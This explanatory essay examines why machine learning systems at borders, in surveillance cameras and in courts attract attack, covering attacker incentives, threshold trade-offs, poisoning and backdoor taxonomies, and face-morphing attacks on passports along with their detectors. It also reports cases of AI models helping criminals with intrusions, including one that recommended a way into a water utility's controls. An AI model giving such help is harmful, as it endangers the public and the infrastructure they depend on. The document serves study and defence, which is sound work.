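# Border control, video surveillance and criminal justice: why high-stakes machine learning systems attract attack

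## What does it mean for a civilian decision system to be a target?

Machine learning is software that works out its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Governments now use it to help decide who may cross a border, whose face in a crowd belongs to a wanted person and which defendants wait for trial in custody. These decisions are high-stakes because they strongly affect someone's liberty, safety, legal status or money. A decision subject is the person a system judges, such as a traveller, passer-by or defendant.

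Machine learning systems used in border control, video surveillance and criminal justice do not work in hostile territory, meaning a place such as a battlefield that an adversary controls or can freely enter. Sven Herpig acknowledged this in *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now called interface), but wrote that they "make a prime target due to the high stakes decisions they produce". Most of the paper concerns machine learning in general or its military uses. Herpig wrote little more than that one sentence about the three civilian fields, so support for the claim has to come from the surrounding argument.

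### Herpig's argument

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can reach. Herpig quotes two machine learning researchers, Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow, who concluded in 2016 that developers had built most machine learning on a threat model "in which there is no opponent". That assumption does little harm in a program that sorts holiday photographs. Herpig thought it was least true in a group of fields that included national security, a category that in the paper also covers policing and the courts.

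Herpig points out that much of the input to a machine learning system comes from outside any environment the defender controls, so an attacker can sometimes change the output without breaking into anything. A payroll program reads figures that the company's own staff typed in, whereas a street camera records anyone who walks past, including people who may have dressed to mislead the system. Afterwards the defender may struggle to tell an attack from an honest mistake, since both appear as a wrong output.

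Herpig also worried about errors that spread. If one model's output is another's input, a single corrupted result can cause a series of wrong decisions unless there is a safeguard, such as a human who must approve each step. A false identification at an airport could later turn up in a visa file or a police check.

These are decent arguments that careless design and uncontrolled inputs make a system easy to attack, and that connections make an attack more harmful, but they don't explain why anyone would attack it. In Herpig's sentence the reason is the stakes alone, and the paper supports this with reasoning rather than a list of incidents. The nearest thing to a case is SenseNets, a Chinese company that supplied facial recognition and crowd analysis to the police. In February 2019 a security researcher found its database open to anyone, with identity numbers, addresses, employers and camera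 sightings for about 2.5 million people. This is good evidence of how much a surveillance system can hold and how badly its owner can guard it, but not of what attackers do, because the researcher did not have to attack anything.

In the same year, Marcus Comiter made a similar forecast in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, naming five areas that such attacks would affect soonest: content filters, the military, law enforcement, civil society, and human tasks that AI is taking over. The list does not name border control or courts, though law enforcement covers a good part of both. Comiter's reasoning was similar to Herpig's, that these areas were attractive targets because they were handing critical tasks to AI.

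Herpig and Comiter both use the word "attack" without moral judgement. Herpig gives the example of a person who wears special glasses to defeat a repressive government's face recognition, and who may have every right to do so. Comiter compares such acts to using Tor or a VPN to hide online activity. In this technical sense, a dissident and a smuggler can carry out the same attack, and whether either of them may do so is a question for law and ethics.

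### How a score becomes a decision

A machine learning model is, roughly, a very large formula with adjustable numbers. To train it, developers repeatedly run examples through the formula, measure how far each output is from the right answer, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. Comiter gives the example of a model trained on hundreds or thousands of photographs to recognize stop signs. The model learns patterns of pixels, such as large areas of red and the shapes of four letters, and identifies stop signs in new images only by detecting those patterns.

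This works well as long as new images resemble the training images. But according to the Belfer Center report, a training set is finite, while an attacker can invent endless variations. A strip of tape in the right place can break a pattern that rain, shade and odd camera angles left intact. Comiter argues that this weakness is inherent in the method, not a programming mistake that a patch could correct.

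In face recognition, the trained model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The software compares two lists and produces a similarity score, *s*. Someone chooses a decision threshold, *t*, and the system declares a match whenever *s* ≥ *t*. A risk score in a court has the same form. It estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss a hearing or break a rule, and a cut-off separates "high risk" from the rest.

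A face matcher can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false match is when it treats two different people as the same person, and a false non-match is when it fails to recognise the same person. Suppose an airport gate checks 1,000 travellers carrying their own passports and 20 impostors carrying someone else's, and that scores run from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Honest travellers stopped (false non-matches) | Impostors admitted (false matches) |
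|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 of 1,000, or 0.5% | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| 0.80 | 30 of 1,000, or 3% | 0 of 20 |

The figures are invented, and a real gate that let in a tenth of impostors would not stay in use for long. But real gates face the same trade-off, because no threshold can eliminate both kinds of error as long as some impostors score higher than some honest travellers.

The match threshold matters to attackers because they do not all want the same error. An impostor at a gate needs a false match, while a wanted man walking past a street camera needs a false non-match. Raising the threshold therefore hinders the impostor and helps the wanted man.

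Street cameras compare each face with a whole watchlist, which increases the chance of a false match. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 per comparison and the list holds 1,000 people, an innocent passer-by has about a 1% chance of setting off an alarm. Ten thousand passers-by then produce around a hundred false alarms. Police who want fewer false alarms will raise the match threshold, which makes it easier for people to evade recognition deliberately.

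A test that pairs photographs of random strangers measures how often a system confuses people who are not trying to fool it. The bottom row of the table might hold for 20 impostors who each picked up a passport at random, but fail for one who looked for a passport whose owner had a similar face. The test makes the same "no opponent" assumption, so a correct error rate can still give little idea of what a determined person could do.

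### What the systems do in 2026

At borders, the main job is to establish that a traveller is the person in the document or the database. The largest new example is the European Entry/Exit System, which replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short stays. According to eu-LISA, the EU agency that publishes the system's statistics, it started on 12 October 2025 and was fully deployed on 10 April 2026. By late September it had registered 210 million entries, and 70,000 people had been refused, according to Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026). The 210 million probably includes departures, because The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) reported a combined 160 million entries and exits in August. "Full deployment" may also overstate what was in place, because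 Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, reported that officials had informally let nine countries put off the complete checks. In the United States, a rule in force since 26 December 2025 lets Customs and Border Protection photograph all foreign nationals on arrival and departure. The agency had piloted exit checks at 57 airports by October 2025, according to Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025), and had equipped a substantial share of international departure gates by July 2026, according to EB5 Insights' *CBP Expands Biometric Exit Controls* (2026).

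A model did not turn those 70,000 people away. In the first quarter of 2026, eu-LISA counted 19,985 refusals. The most common reason, in 7,202 cases, was that travellers had not sufficiently justified the purpose and conditions of their stay. Another 4,353 had already used up the days they could spend in the area. Counting days requires a calendar and a reliable record of entries and exits, and the biometric check links that record to the right person. Someone who has run out of days has an obvious reason to impersonate somebody else or to want the record changed.

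Video surveillance systems find people in footage, follow them from camera to camera and compare their faces with stored ones. As people walk by, live facial recognition compares their faces with a watchlist the operator has already drawn up. In a retrospective search, an investigator takes a still from a recording and looks for the same face in a collection of photographs. Live facial recognition is spreading beyond the police. In October 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the UK's Immigration Enforcement had set rules for its own deployments, with safeguards for watchlists, terms for working with the police and accuracy thresholds. A street camera can now serve border control, so video surveillance and border control are not clearly separate domains.

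Criminal justice differs from the other two areas because many of its tools involve no camera and rather little machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, which a number of American courts use before trial, converts nine facts about a defendant's age and record into points. Judges see the resulting scores when they decide on release. Other tools inform sentencing, prison placement or parole. American states and counties choose their own tools, so there is no obvious counterpart to the European running total. The input is the important feature for an attacker, because a missing conviction or a wrong date of birth will change the score, while wearing a pattern designed to fool a camera will have no effect on it.

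### Ways to attack, and what attackers want

Six ways of attacking matter for these systems.

| Way of attacking | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes what a system sees so that it misses or misjudges something | A wanted person hides from a camera's face detector |
| Impersonation | Makes a system take one person for another | A traveller passes a gate on a stranger's passport |
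| Poisoning | Corrupts the data from which a system learns | Someone slips altered photographs into a training set |
| Extraction | Gets training data, or the workings of the model, out of the system | Repeated queries show whether a person's photograph was in the training set |
| Ordinary intrusion | Breaks into the computers, accounts or databases around a model | A hacker deletes a face from a watchlist |
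| Insider manipulation | Misuses authorised access | A clerk alters an arrest record that feeds a risk score |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the standard reference on attacks on the learning itself, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on predictive systems by what the attacker breaks. An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the system, an integrity violation makes it produce the output the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. Evasion is an integrity violation that happens after deployment. Impersonation has no class of its own and mostly falls under evasion, since in both cases the attacker alters the input to get a chosen result. Poisoning happens during training and can either wreck a model or steer it.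 One variety, the backdoor, requires access to both the training data and the finished system, because the attacker plants a pattern in the data and later shows the same pattern to the system.

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Researchers study the white-box case largely to learn the worst an attacker could do, while the black-box case is the most practical. Most people subject to these systems' decisions are in a weaker position than the standard black-box attacker, who can usually query the model as many times as needed. A traveller who wants to practise on a real border gate, for example, gets very few tries. For systems that generate text, the taxonomy adds prompt injection, in which someone places text in a document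 so that a language model reading it treats the text as an instruction.

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) points out that the scheme's index lists *model poisoning* under three different identifiers, and this overlap makes the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use. A more important limit for borders, cameras and courts is that Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks that resemble traditional hacking to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so the last two rows of the table largely fall outside their scheme. Herpig wanted defenders to consider old and new weaknesses together, which seems right here because watchlists, travel histories and criminal records sit in ordinary databases.

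Herpig gives the example of a face recognition system trained on pictures of criminals. If an attacker deleted every picture of a person with blue eyes from the training data, Herpig suggests, the system might let blue-eyed criminals pass. That could happen if the model learned what criminals look like, but a watchlist camera's model learns to compare faces in general, and the list of wanted people is a separate file. A blue-eyed fugitive would gain far more from getting their photograph removed from that list than from corrupting the model's training, and would need a hacker or an accomplice in the records office to do it.

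Herpig lists five aims for attackers. They may steal information, as anyone who reached the SenseNets data before the researcher could have done. They may degrade a system's performance until people stop trusting it. Comiter describes an attacker who makes a security camera raise the alarm at stray cats and blowing trees until the staff switch it off and an intruder can walk in. Attackers may also disrupt a system, putting it out of action for a while, or manipulate it to get a particular result, such as an open gate or a low score. Or they may use it only to reach other systems on the same network.

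A single system can attract people with different aims, and a defence against one may not stop another. Herpig contrasts a criminal group after money, a company after a rival's designs and an intelligence service engaged in espionage. At a border, someone who wants to bring people through on false identities for years needs the gates to work smoothly for everyone else, and the false identities may never be discovered. Someone who wants to embarrass the government needs a long queue, which will be in the news by evening.

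## Why do high stakes attract attackers?

Someone who would gain from a wrong decision still has to weigh that gain against the expense and danger of bringing it about. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* and is then worth *B* to the attacker. It costs *c* whether or not it works, and with probability *q* it ends in capture and a penalty *F*. On average, the attack pays when

*p·B* > *c* + *q·F*

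In an invented example, a traveller with a false identity has a 60% chance of getting through (*p* = 0.6). The identity costs 1,500 euros (*c*), and the traveller runs a 10% risk of capture (*q* = 0.1), with a penalty equivalent to 20,000 euros (*F*). The expected cost, *c* + *qF*, is therefore 3,500 euros. If entry is worth 10,000 euros, the expected gain is 6,000 euros and the attack is worthwhile. If entry is worth 1,000 euros, the expected gain is 600 euros and the traveller is better off staying at home. The traveller breaks even when entry is worth about 5,800 euros.

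Herpig's claim that high stakes make these systems a prime target amounts to saying that *B* is large. A large *B* is enough to attract attackers only if the other quantities stay the same, and often they won't. A government that knows how much a decision matters can hire more guards and punish fraud more heavily.

This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. In his account, offenders need no special psychology; they differ from other people because "their benefits and costs differ". Becker also expressed prison terms in money, by adding lost earnings to the value a person places on lost freedom. One can do the same for *B* when the prize is release from custody. The inequality above is cruder than Becker's model because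 it ignores whether a person likes or dislikes risk.

*F* should include only the harm that getting caught adds to what the person already faces. A wanted man whom a camera would otherwise recognise faces arrest either way, so getting caught in a disguise adds little to his punishment. For him the test is close to *p·B* > *c*, and *c* is small if the disguise is just a hat. A traveller with a valid visa who is tempted to lie about something minor has much more to lose. High stakes can therefore weaken deterrence as well as increase the reward.

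### Scores that people can change

Becker's offender chooses only whether to commit the offence. A person facing a machine learning system can also choose how much to change the input, since a small change may be enough. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant knows the rule and may alter their own features, the facts the rule takes into account, but doing so takes money or effort. Jury wants to judge contestants by their original features, while Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much of either.

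In symbols, a person with features *x* chooses new features *x′* to maximise

*B·f(x′) − c(x, x′)*

where *f* is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and *c(x, x′)* is the cost of the change. People whom the rule already accepts do nothing. Everyone else looks for the cheapest change that would get them accepted, and makes it only if it costs less than *B*.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If schools selected pupils on that basis, parents could buy large numbers of books that nobody reads. This breaks no rule, so the theory covers much behaviour that a court would not call an attack.

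Suppose a score runs from 0 to 100, the threshold for acceptance is 60 and each extra point costs *k* = 500 euros. If acceptance is worth *B* = 1,000 euros, people will pay for up to two points, so only those scoring between 58 and 60 have a reason to pay. If it is worth 10,000 euros, the range extends down to 40. The range is *B/k* points wide, so it grows in proportion to the value of acceptance.

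The chance of failure or capture narrows the band to (*p·B − q·F*)/*k* points. With the traveller's figures for *p*, *q* and *F*, the band is eight points wide at the higher stakes and disappears at the lower stakes.

Scores are much harder to change in some systems than in others. Most defendants have almost no way to manipulate the Public Safety Assessment, the American pretrial score, because they cannot change their age or criminal history. If someone can get the underlying record altered, though, the money or effort needed for a bribe or a break-in hardly depends on how many points the defendant needs, so even a defendant with a very bad score could gain from it.

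### What a stricter threshold costs honest people

Jury's obvious reply is to raise the threshold. If everyone can afford 20 points, a threshold of 80 lets in the people who started at 60 or above and keeps out the rest. The rule is accurate again, but someone with an honest score of 70 must now spend 5,000 euros on ten more points or fail, even though they already qualify. At the lower stakes, a threshold of 62 would have been enough, and the same person would have paid nothing.

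In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* as the average cost of getting accepted for people who deserve acceptance. Their baseline is the threshold that would be most accurate if nobody gamed the system. For a broad class of costs, they prove that any rule that is more accurate than this baseline when people do game the system also increases the social burden. Of the thresholds worth considering, the most accurate one under gaming imposes the heaviest burden, so they recommend that institutions consider a threshold between it and the baseline.

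The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the approval threshold widened the gap in burden at every price they tried for raising a score by one point. They assumed those prices rather than measuring them, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

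In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied what happens when some groups must pay more than others for the same change. Suppose that 60 is still the right standard for everyone and acceptance is worth 10,000 euros, but each extra point costs rich applicants 500 euros and poor applicants 1,000. Rich applicants can then add 20 points and poor applicants only 10. With a threshold of 75, rich applicants get in from an honest score of 55, while poor applicants need 65. The rule therefore admits some unqualified rich people and rejects some qualified poor ones, and any single threshold makes at least one of these errors. Hu and colleagues also found cases in which subsidising the poorer group left both groups worse off, because the institution responded by raising its threshold.

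Border gates have a simpler version of this problem. When a stricter match threshold stops honest travellers, they can't buy a better score, so they are delayed and questioned.

The best rule may also be impossible to compute in a reasonable time. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for *separable* costs, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new state and a value for the old one. They proved that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method always works and computer scientists doubt that one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that locally best rules, which no small change would improve, can also be hard to find. These are worst-case results, so a designer may still find a decent rule for a particular gate or score.

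### What replaces hostile territory

An adversary on a battlefield can tamper with what a sensor picks up because the adversary controls the ground, whereas a border gate cannot work unless the traveller comes to the sensor. According to Herpig, what attackers can do depends on what they know about the model, which data and actions they can observe, and which parts they can alter. The people a system makes decisions about usually know little and observe little beyond the result, but they can nearly always alter some of the input, because it is their own face, document or answer.

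Many attackers can also try again, so a method that usually fails can still be worth using. A refused applicant may be able to reapply, although an impostor at a gate gets few attempts. If each attempt at impersonation has a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of capture, and the person stops after either, they have about a 54% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and about a 27% chance of being caught.

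Repeated attempts help an impostor, who needs to succeed only once, but they work against a fugitive, who has to avoid recognition every time. If a disguise defeats a street camera nine times out of ten, a person who walks past every day has only about a 35% chance of going ten days without being recognized. The fugitive also gets no rejection to learn from, and may find out that the disguise failed only when the police arrive.

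A third difference from the battlefield is that the same model may be used in many places. An attacker can then develop a method once and spread the cost over many uses. Suppose a forger spends 50,000 euros developing a method and 200 on each use, with the same chances and penalty as in the traveller's case. For a single client, the attack pays only if entry is worth more than 87,000 euros. With a hundred clients, the threshold is 4,500 euros each. But each additional use also gives investigators another chance to discover the method.

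### Who stands to gain

| Possible attacker | What they want | What affects their calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subjects | Entry, anonymity or release | They supply the input, but most have little technical skill |
| Smugglers and organised crime | Fees from clients, or safe passage for people and goods | They can spread the cost of a method over many uses |
| Foreign states | Travel under false names, or records about another country's people | They have large budgets, and staff who work from home are hard to arrest |
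| Insiders | Bribes, favours or revenge | They already have access, but logs may identify them |
| Rivals | To get a competitor, former partner or political opponent stopped or flagged | The victim is the one who has to face the system |
| Protesters | Anonymity at a demonstration, or publicity for a system's faults | Some would accept arrest for the cause |

The calculation fits smugglers best, since they run a business and think in terms of prices. It fits protesters less well, because their gain may be political and go mostly to other people. A protester who wants a public trial might count capture as a benefit.

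Foreign states can have a reason to attack even if they don't want to change any particular decision. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a hacker whose activity fitted Russian state espionage and who stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The theft didn't involve an attack on a model, but border systems depend on records like these, which are valuable to a spy regardless of who is allowed to cross.

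An attacker usually wants to avoid a match or a high risk score, but a rival wants to cause one for someone else. The victim bears the consequences and so is the person most likely to complain, but officials may have trouble telling that complaint from an ordinary denial.

Medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018). Some hospitals and doctors practise "upcoding", choosing the billing codes that bring in the most money. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses, which would make it possible to redirect payments by altering a scan. They built image classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, and fooled all three, both with and without full knowledge of the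 model. They also considered a simpler fraud, submitting a scan from a patient who really has the disease, and pointed out that software could catch it by checking whether the image belonged to the right person. The incentives resemble those at a border, except that a doctor submits claims all year and can gain from many small deceptions, while a traveller may need only one large one.

### Cheaper methods, penalties and skill

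An attack with an expected gain may still be a poor choice. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence only if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do, including other offences. Becker cited evidence that offenders do switch between offences. At a border checkpoint, the alternatives to attacking the system include bribing an official, forging or stealing a document, and avoiding the checkpoint.

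For the traveller who values entry at 10,000 euros, fooling the gate leaves an average profit of 2,500 euros. A bribe that costs 4,000 euros and works 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of capture and the same penalty, would leave an average of 4,000 euros, making it the better choice. Each extra 1,000 euros that entry is worth adds 900 euros to the average profit from the bribe, but only 600 to the profit from fooling the gate. Higher stakes therefore make reliable methods, even expensive ones, more attractive relative to less reliable tricks.

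These prices are invented, and real ones would vary by place. Still, this seems the most serious objection to reading Herpig's claim as specific to machine learning. High stakes give people a reason to corrupt the decision by any available means, and attacking the model is only one of them. If a government makes its gates very hard to fool, more people may try to bribe its officers.

Whether people try to deceive a system also depends on whether they have an honest alternative. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits and penalties to the game between Jury and Contestant. In its worked example, a loan applicant can earn a genuine credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport their assets at a cost of 0.2, with a penalty of 2 if an audit exposes the lie. The applicant lies when the chance of detection is 5%, because the expected cost of lying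 is only 0.3, but earns the credential when the chance is 40% and the expected cost rises to 1.0. A traveller with no lawful way to enter a country has no honest option, so deterrence can only make them give up or look for another unlawful route.

Deterrence also depends on detection. Becker drew on studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which a higher probability of punishment usually reduced offending more than a harsher punishment did. He inferred that offenders like risk, but according to a reference entry hosted by FindLaw, Brown and Reynolds showed in 1973 that this does not follow from a slightly different version of the formula. The studies concern offences such as burglary and car theft, whose victims know that something has happened, whereas a traveller who deceives a face matcher may go unnoticed. If *q* falls from 10% to 1%, the traveller's expected penalty drops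 from 2,000 euros to 200, and the government would have to multiply the punishment by ten to compensate.

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, that exchange makes no difference to a would-be cheat, who responds only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, but it makes a large difference to an honest person whom the system wrongly accuses. They show that an institution which doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. In the earlier invented airport example, the stricter threshold stopped 30 honest travellers and 20 impostors. If officials treated every failed match as attempted fraud, three in five of the people they accused would be innocent.

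An attack also takes skill, and most defendants and travellers couldn't compute a pattern that fools a camera. The standard theory assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly, but Milli and colleagues accept that real people learn gradually. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. So one skilled person can be enough if others can copy the method or pay for it. The calculation can't show how often people have actually attacked border, camera and court systems.

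### How AI tools change the cost of an attack

By 2026, AI models could supply some of the missing skill. The strongest evidence concerns ordinary intrusion. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, partly on how much the model could contribute to the harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

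Technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score, at 0.28 (1 would be a perfect correlation). That fits the idea that unskilled attackers can now get substantial help. But Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they say that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study also doesn't measure what an attack cost with and without AI, which is needed for the calculation. Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

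Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money and politically motivated individuals, who together make up much of the table of possible attackers. According to CyberScoop, one was a lone activist who used stolen access keys to target European political parties. Anthropic judged that such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what a small group can now do but are weak evidence of what the average criminal does.

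eSecurity Planet's *AI Cybercrime Report Warns of Emerging AI-Powered Threats* gives an example of both the help and its limits. An attacker used mainstream AI models to break into several Mexican government organisations. The AI then found a control interface at a city water utility and recommended a way in, although the attacker had no experience with industrial equipment. The attempt on the utility failed.

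Other researchers say AI has changed the speed and scale of attacks more than the methods. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers* (2026) reports that attackers now need less expertise, while their techniques often remain familiar. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions* reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025, but also found that AI mostly enhanced existing methods. Some of that increase may come from established attackers adopting AI, in which case total attacks would have grown more slowly.

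In the traveller's calculation, if the attack costs 300 euros instead of 1,500, the break-even point falls from about 5,800 euros to 3,800. Even a free attack would be worthwhile only for stakes above 3,300 euros, because the risk of punishment remains. If AI also raised the chance of success from 60% to 80%, the break-even point for a 300-euro attack would fall to about 2,900 euros. These savings apply mainly to people who break into databases. A language model that writes malware is little help to a traveller who needs to look like someone else at a gate, so cheaper hacking gives that traveller, or the smuggler they pay, a reason to attack the stored record instead.

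## Can two people share one passport?

A border gate compares the traveller's face with a photograph stored in the passport. In many countries the applicant supplies that photograph, so a person can influence the comparison years before reaching the gate. In 2014 Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni of the University of Bologna described one way to do this in a conference paper, "The Magic Passport". An applicant could submit a portrait blended from two people's faces, known as a face morph, and both people could then travel on the passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide for passport offices and border agencies, credit the Bologna paper with the first academic description of the attack.

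Even then, human checks seemed to offer little protection. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) reports that face comparison experts in a study by the Bologna researchers failed to recognise any of 18 altered photographs as morphs.

### How the attack works

In the attack the literature usually describes, an accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport in their own name, but with a photograph that morphs their face with a criminal's. The photograph resembles the applicant, so the official issues the passport. The chip, the printing and the name are all genuine. The criminal then uses the passport at the border, where their face matches the photograph well enough to pass the gate and a search for the name returns the accomplice's clean record.

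Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arc2Morph* that the morph must look like a real photograph of the applicant and also match both people in the gate's software, so not every pair will work. Ngan and Grother expect an alert official to notice a blend of a man and a woman, but think a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much harder to spot. Someone who knows both people will recognise them in the morph, but an official who knows neither will see only an unfamiliar face.

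In this form of impersonation, the face recognition model works as its developers intended, but the picture it uses for comparison is false. The attack also suits smugglers, because the accomplice has to apply only once and the passport may stay valid for ten years. In Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate named labour crime, modern slavery and terrorism among the crimes that morphs could make easier.

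### Why a match threshold lets morphs through

Raising the decision threshold would stop a half-resemblance from counting as a match, but it could also reject honest travellers, who do not look exactly like their passport photographs either. Naser Damer of the research institute Fraunhofer IGD, quoted in Biometric Update's *Fraunhofer develops a system to address face morphing attacks in border control*, pointed out that a passport is valid for ten years and that the machine has to recognise its owner throughout. Poor light or a bad camera angle lowers the similarity score further. According to Ngan and Grother, a morph tends to score between a typical pair of photographs of one person and a typical pair of different people, which is also where an honest traveller with an old photograph may score.

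Some simple geometry helps to explain why half a face goes so far. One can picture the list of numbers that the software makes from each photograph as an arrow. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the two contributors' own photographs have a similarity of *r*, and the morph's arrow points exactly halfway between theirs. Each contributor's similarity to the morph is then

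√((1 + *r*) / 2)

Two people with a similarity of 0.2 would each score about 0.77 against their morph, and even two people with a similarity of zero would each score 0.71. If an honest traveller with a nine-year-old photograph scores 0.7, the gate's threshold has to be lower than that to admit them, so both contributors get in too. Real morphs land only roughly between the two faces, and a fresh picture at the gate also lowers the contributors' scores somewhat.

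Di Domenico and colleagues tested morphs against three commercial face recognition systems, with thresholds that would let through one ordinary impostor in a thousand, the reference setting for electronic passports. On a set of real faces, 98.7% of the morphs from their new generator matched both contributors on all three systems. The figure for seven older methods ranged from about 70% to 96%. On a second set, of computer-generated faces, the new generator's figure was only 63.6%, which Di Domenico and colleagues attribute to the artificial pictures of each "person" varying more than real ones do. Both results come from one comparison picture per person, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a criminal could reuse the same passport.

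Better face recognition has not solved the problem. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST told a workshop that leading developers' systems had become much less likely to miss genuine matches over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had improved little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. This is probably to be expected, because training software to recognise people despite larger changes in appearance also trains it to overlook some of the differences between a morph and its contributors. NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart will eventually help, since it requires software to detect small differences between similar faces.

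### How software looks for morphs

A *single-image* detector examines only the suspect photograph. It looks for traces of blending, such as doubled edges around the iris, uneven skin texture or faint patterns in the image noise. Developers train it on morphs and genuine portraits. It suits a passport office handling a new application, when the official may have no other trustworthy picture of the applicant.

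A *differential* detector compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a live picture from a border gate. Some of these detectors calculate the difference between the lists of numbers that represent the two photographs, then pass that difference to a trained classifier. Others try to undo the blending by removing the live person's face from the document photograph and checking whether another person's face remains.

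Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, blended the document photograph with the live one and measured how much closer the result was to the live face. Blending should change little if the document shows only the traveller, whereas with a morph it dilutes the other person's face and raises the similarity. In the idealised geometry above, the morph that scored 0.77 against the live face would rise to 0.94, while a recent genuine photograph that started at 0.95 would rise only to 0.99. But a genuine old photograph that started at 0.75 would also rise to 0.94. Jin and colleagues expect good recognition software to place all photographs of one person close enough together to avoid this, but Ngan and Grother warn that ageing can affect the scores of differential detectors.

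Ngan and Grother found that single-image detectors work well on morphs from generators seen in training, but wrote that accuracy on unfamiliar kinds is "often very poor". Differential detectors were more consistent across all the morphing methods NIST tested. This is probably because they mostly compare identities, and every morph has to contain a second identity, whereas the traces left in the image vary by generator.

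An early result shows that a single-image detector may work well on only a narrow range of morphs. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of one set of morphs, made with a technique the university had also developed.

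Detection has since improved considerably. One of the leading differential detectors in NIST's evaluation now catches roughly 72% of morphs at the same 1% false alarm rate, according to Ngan's May 2026 presentation. *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* (Biometric Update, October 2025) reported that the best detectors are approaching 2% for both kinds of error on low-quality morphs, which experts regard as good enough for operational use. A skilled attacker would presumably not submit a low-quality morph, so the 72% figure seems the better guide to how detectors would perform against skilled attackers.

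### What a printer does to a detector

In some countries, applicants still hand in a paper photograph, which the passport office scans. Printing breaks an image into dots of ink, and scanning adds noise. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) measured how this affects single-image detectors. They printed and scanned 204 genuine portraits and 5,483 morphs of six kinds, then ran eight detectors trained only on digital images.

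Each detector's score is its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs it misses equals the share of genuine photographs it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives 50%. The eight detectors averaged 11.00% on the digital originals and about 42% after printing and scanning. Doubling the scanner's resolution barely changed the average, and a second scanner gave similar results.

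The best detector's error rate rose from 1.06% to between 7% and 8.5%, although it was still wrong about 27% of the time on one of the six kinds of morph. Its developers had trained it on simulated traces of blending in general, which may be why it did better. The worst detector, which Paulo and colleagues had built themselves, went from 5.10% to over 75%. This was much worse than guessing, because it rated most kinds of printed morph as more genuine than the real portraits. It relied on fine repeating patterns in the image, which printing disturbs.

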